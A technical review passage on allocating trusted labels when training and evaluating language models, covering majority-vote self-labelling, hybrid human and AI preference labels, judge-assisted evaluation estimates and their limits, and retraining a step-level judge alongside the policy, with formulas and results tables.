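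In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask which problems to label when the budget covers only 20% of them. They label the rest by majority vote among the policy's own answers. They measure the value of a true label by the Euclidean distance between the GRPO advantages computed with that label and those computed with the majority-vote label.

Suppose four of eight answers share the same mistake, two are right and two are wrong in other ways. The majority vote gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The true label gives the two right answers +1.73 and the rest −0.58, so the distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.0. If the majority answer is right instead, the distance is zero and getting the true label would change nothing. If none of the eight answers is right, the distance is 2.8. The true label then gives every answer an advantage of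 zero, so the policy avoids learning the common mistake but learns nothing else from these answers.

Calculating this distance requires the label, so small classifiers predict it from the policy's internal activations, the answer lengths and how the votes split. The method keeps the majority vote where it looks reliable, obtains labels where the predicted distance is largest, and drops the remaining problems. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests.

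| Labels used to train Qwen3 | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest actual distance, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| True labels for 20% by predicted distance, doubtful problems dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
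| True labels for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Training with labels on randomly chosen problems still collapsed and did no better than training on majority votes alone. But targeting is only part of the explanation. When Wang, Lu and colleagues discarded the majority votes and trained only on the labelled 20%, every other way of choosing problems, including random choice, did better than before, so the majority votes had been harming training. Targeting also helped, since results got worse when they replaced the predicted distances with random choice and kept the rest of the method. On the smallest model, labelling 40% of the problems worked as well as labelling all of them.

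These AI labels came from the policy itself, and a separate judge might make less damaging mistakes. Even so, a developer should test whether AI labels help at all before deciding how many trusted labels to add.

Trusted effort can also go into improving the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of leaky code tests in which repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

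### Combining human and AI labels

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) proposed deciding for each preference pair whether a person or a language model should label it. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and AI labels, then chose the mix with the best prediction. Reward models trained on that mix did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. AI judges have improved a lot since 2024, so the pairs worth sending to people have probably changed.

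When the aim is to measure a policy, people can label a random sample of the outputs that the judge has already labelled. The developer then computes

estimate = trusted average on the sample + b × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample).

If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the best choice of b reduces the number of trusted labels needed by a fraction ρ². For the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, ρ² is 0.47 when 40% of answers are right. With unlimited AI verdicts, 200 trusted labels would then measure the policy's accuracy as precisely as 378 would without the AI verdicts.

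*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) in the estimate. The method can also allow the judge's accuracy to vary between groups of outputs, which matters if the judge marks algebra more accurately than geometry.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no such method can use AI verdicts to reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

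For example, suppose a model and its judge each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge grades the model's answers by comparing them with its own. In the best case, the judge is wrong only on questions the model got right. It then rejects 20% of the model's answers, half of them wrongly. That makes ρ² 0.44, so a measurement that would take 1,000 trusted labels without the judge still takes about 560 with it.

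The limit applies to evaluation and doesn't set a minimum number of labels for training, where a policy can learn despite unmeasured random errors. It also doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model. In the 200-answer example, 84% of the judge's verdicts were right, compared with 40% of the policy's answers. The limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, who may not have a more accurate judge.

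### Retraining the judge with the policy

Since a judge's labels go stale as the policy changes, developers can keep training the judge too. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, did this for computer use, programming and the household text game ALFWorld. In the first and last of these, the judge votes three times on each step of an attempt, +1 for good and −1 for bad. The step's reward is

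R = O + average vote,

where O is +1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. Each vote then earns the judge R × vote, so the judge learns to agree with R.

The trusted outcome sets the direction of the judge's training. The average vote always lies between −1 and +1, so R never has the opposite sign to O. The judge therefore learns which steps tend to come before success. It needs many attempts to learn this, because a good step counts as bad if the attempt later fails.

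Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that if the judge's votes predict the outcome with a positive J, then with enough votes the judge can reliably score steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones. With a J of 0.2, for example, their bound guarantees 95% reliability only with about 300 or more votes per step.

The judge also needs examples of both success and failure. A language model therefore rewrites tasks to make them harder when the policy succeeds more than 80% of the time, and easier when it succeeds less than 20% of the time.

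| | Judge's accuracy on steps, ALFWorld | Policy's success, ALFWorld | Judge's accuracy on steps, computer use | Policy's success, computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 39.0% | 86.0% | 40.4% |
| Policy trained, judge fixed | 47.0% | 51.1% | 86.0% | 48.3% |
| Judge trained too | 52.4% | 55.6% | 88.7% | 49.6% |
| Tasks adjusted too | 56.4% | 60.2% | 91.3% | 52.1% |

Most of the policy's improvement came while the judge was fixed. Retraining the judge added 4.5 points in ALFWorld but only 1.3 in computer use, or 3 of the 230 test tasks. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that a policy trained on the retrained judge's step scores did better than one trained on outcome labels that relied on human work. But the judge had itself learned from trusted outcomes. The method needs no human labels for individual steps, but it does need a trusted verdict on every attempt while the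 judge is learning.
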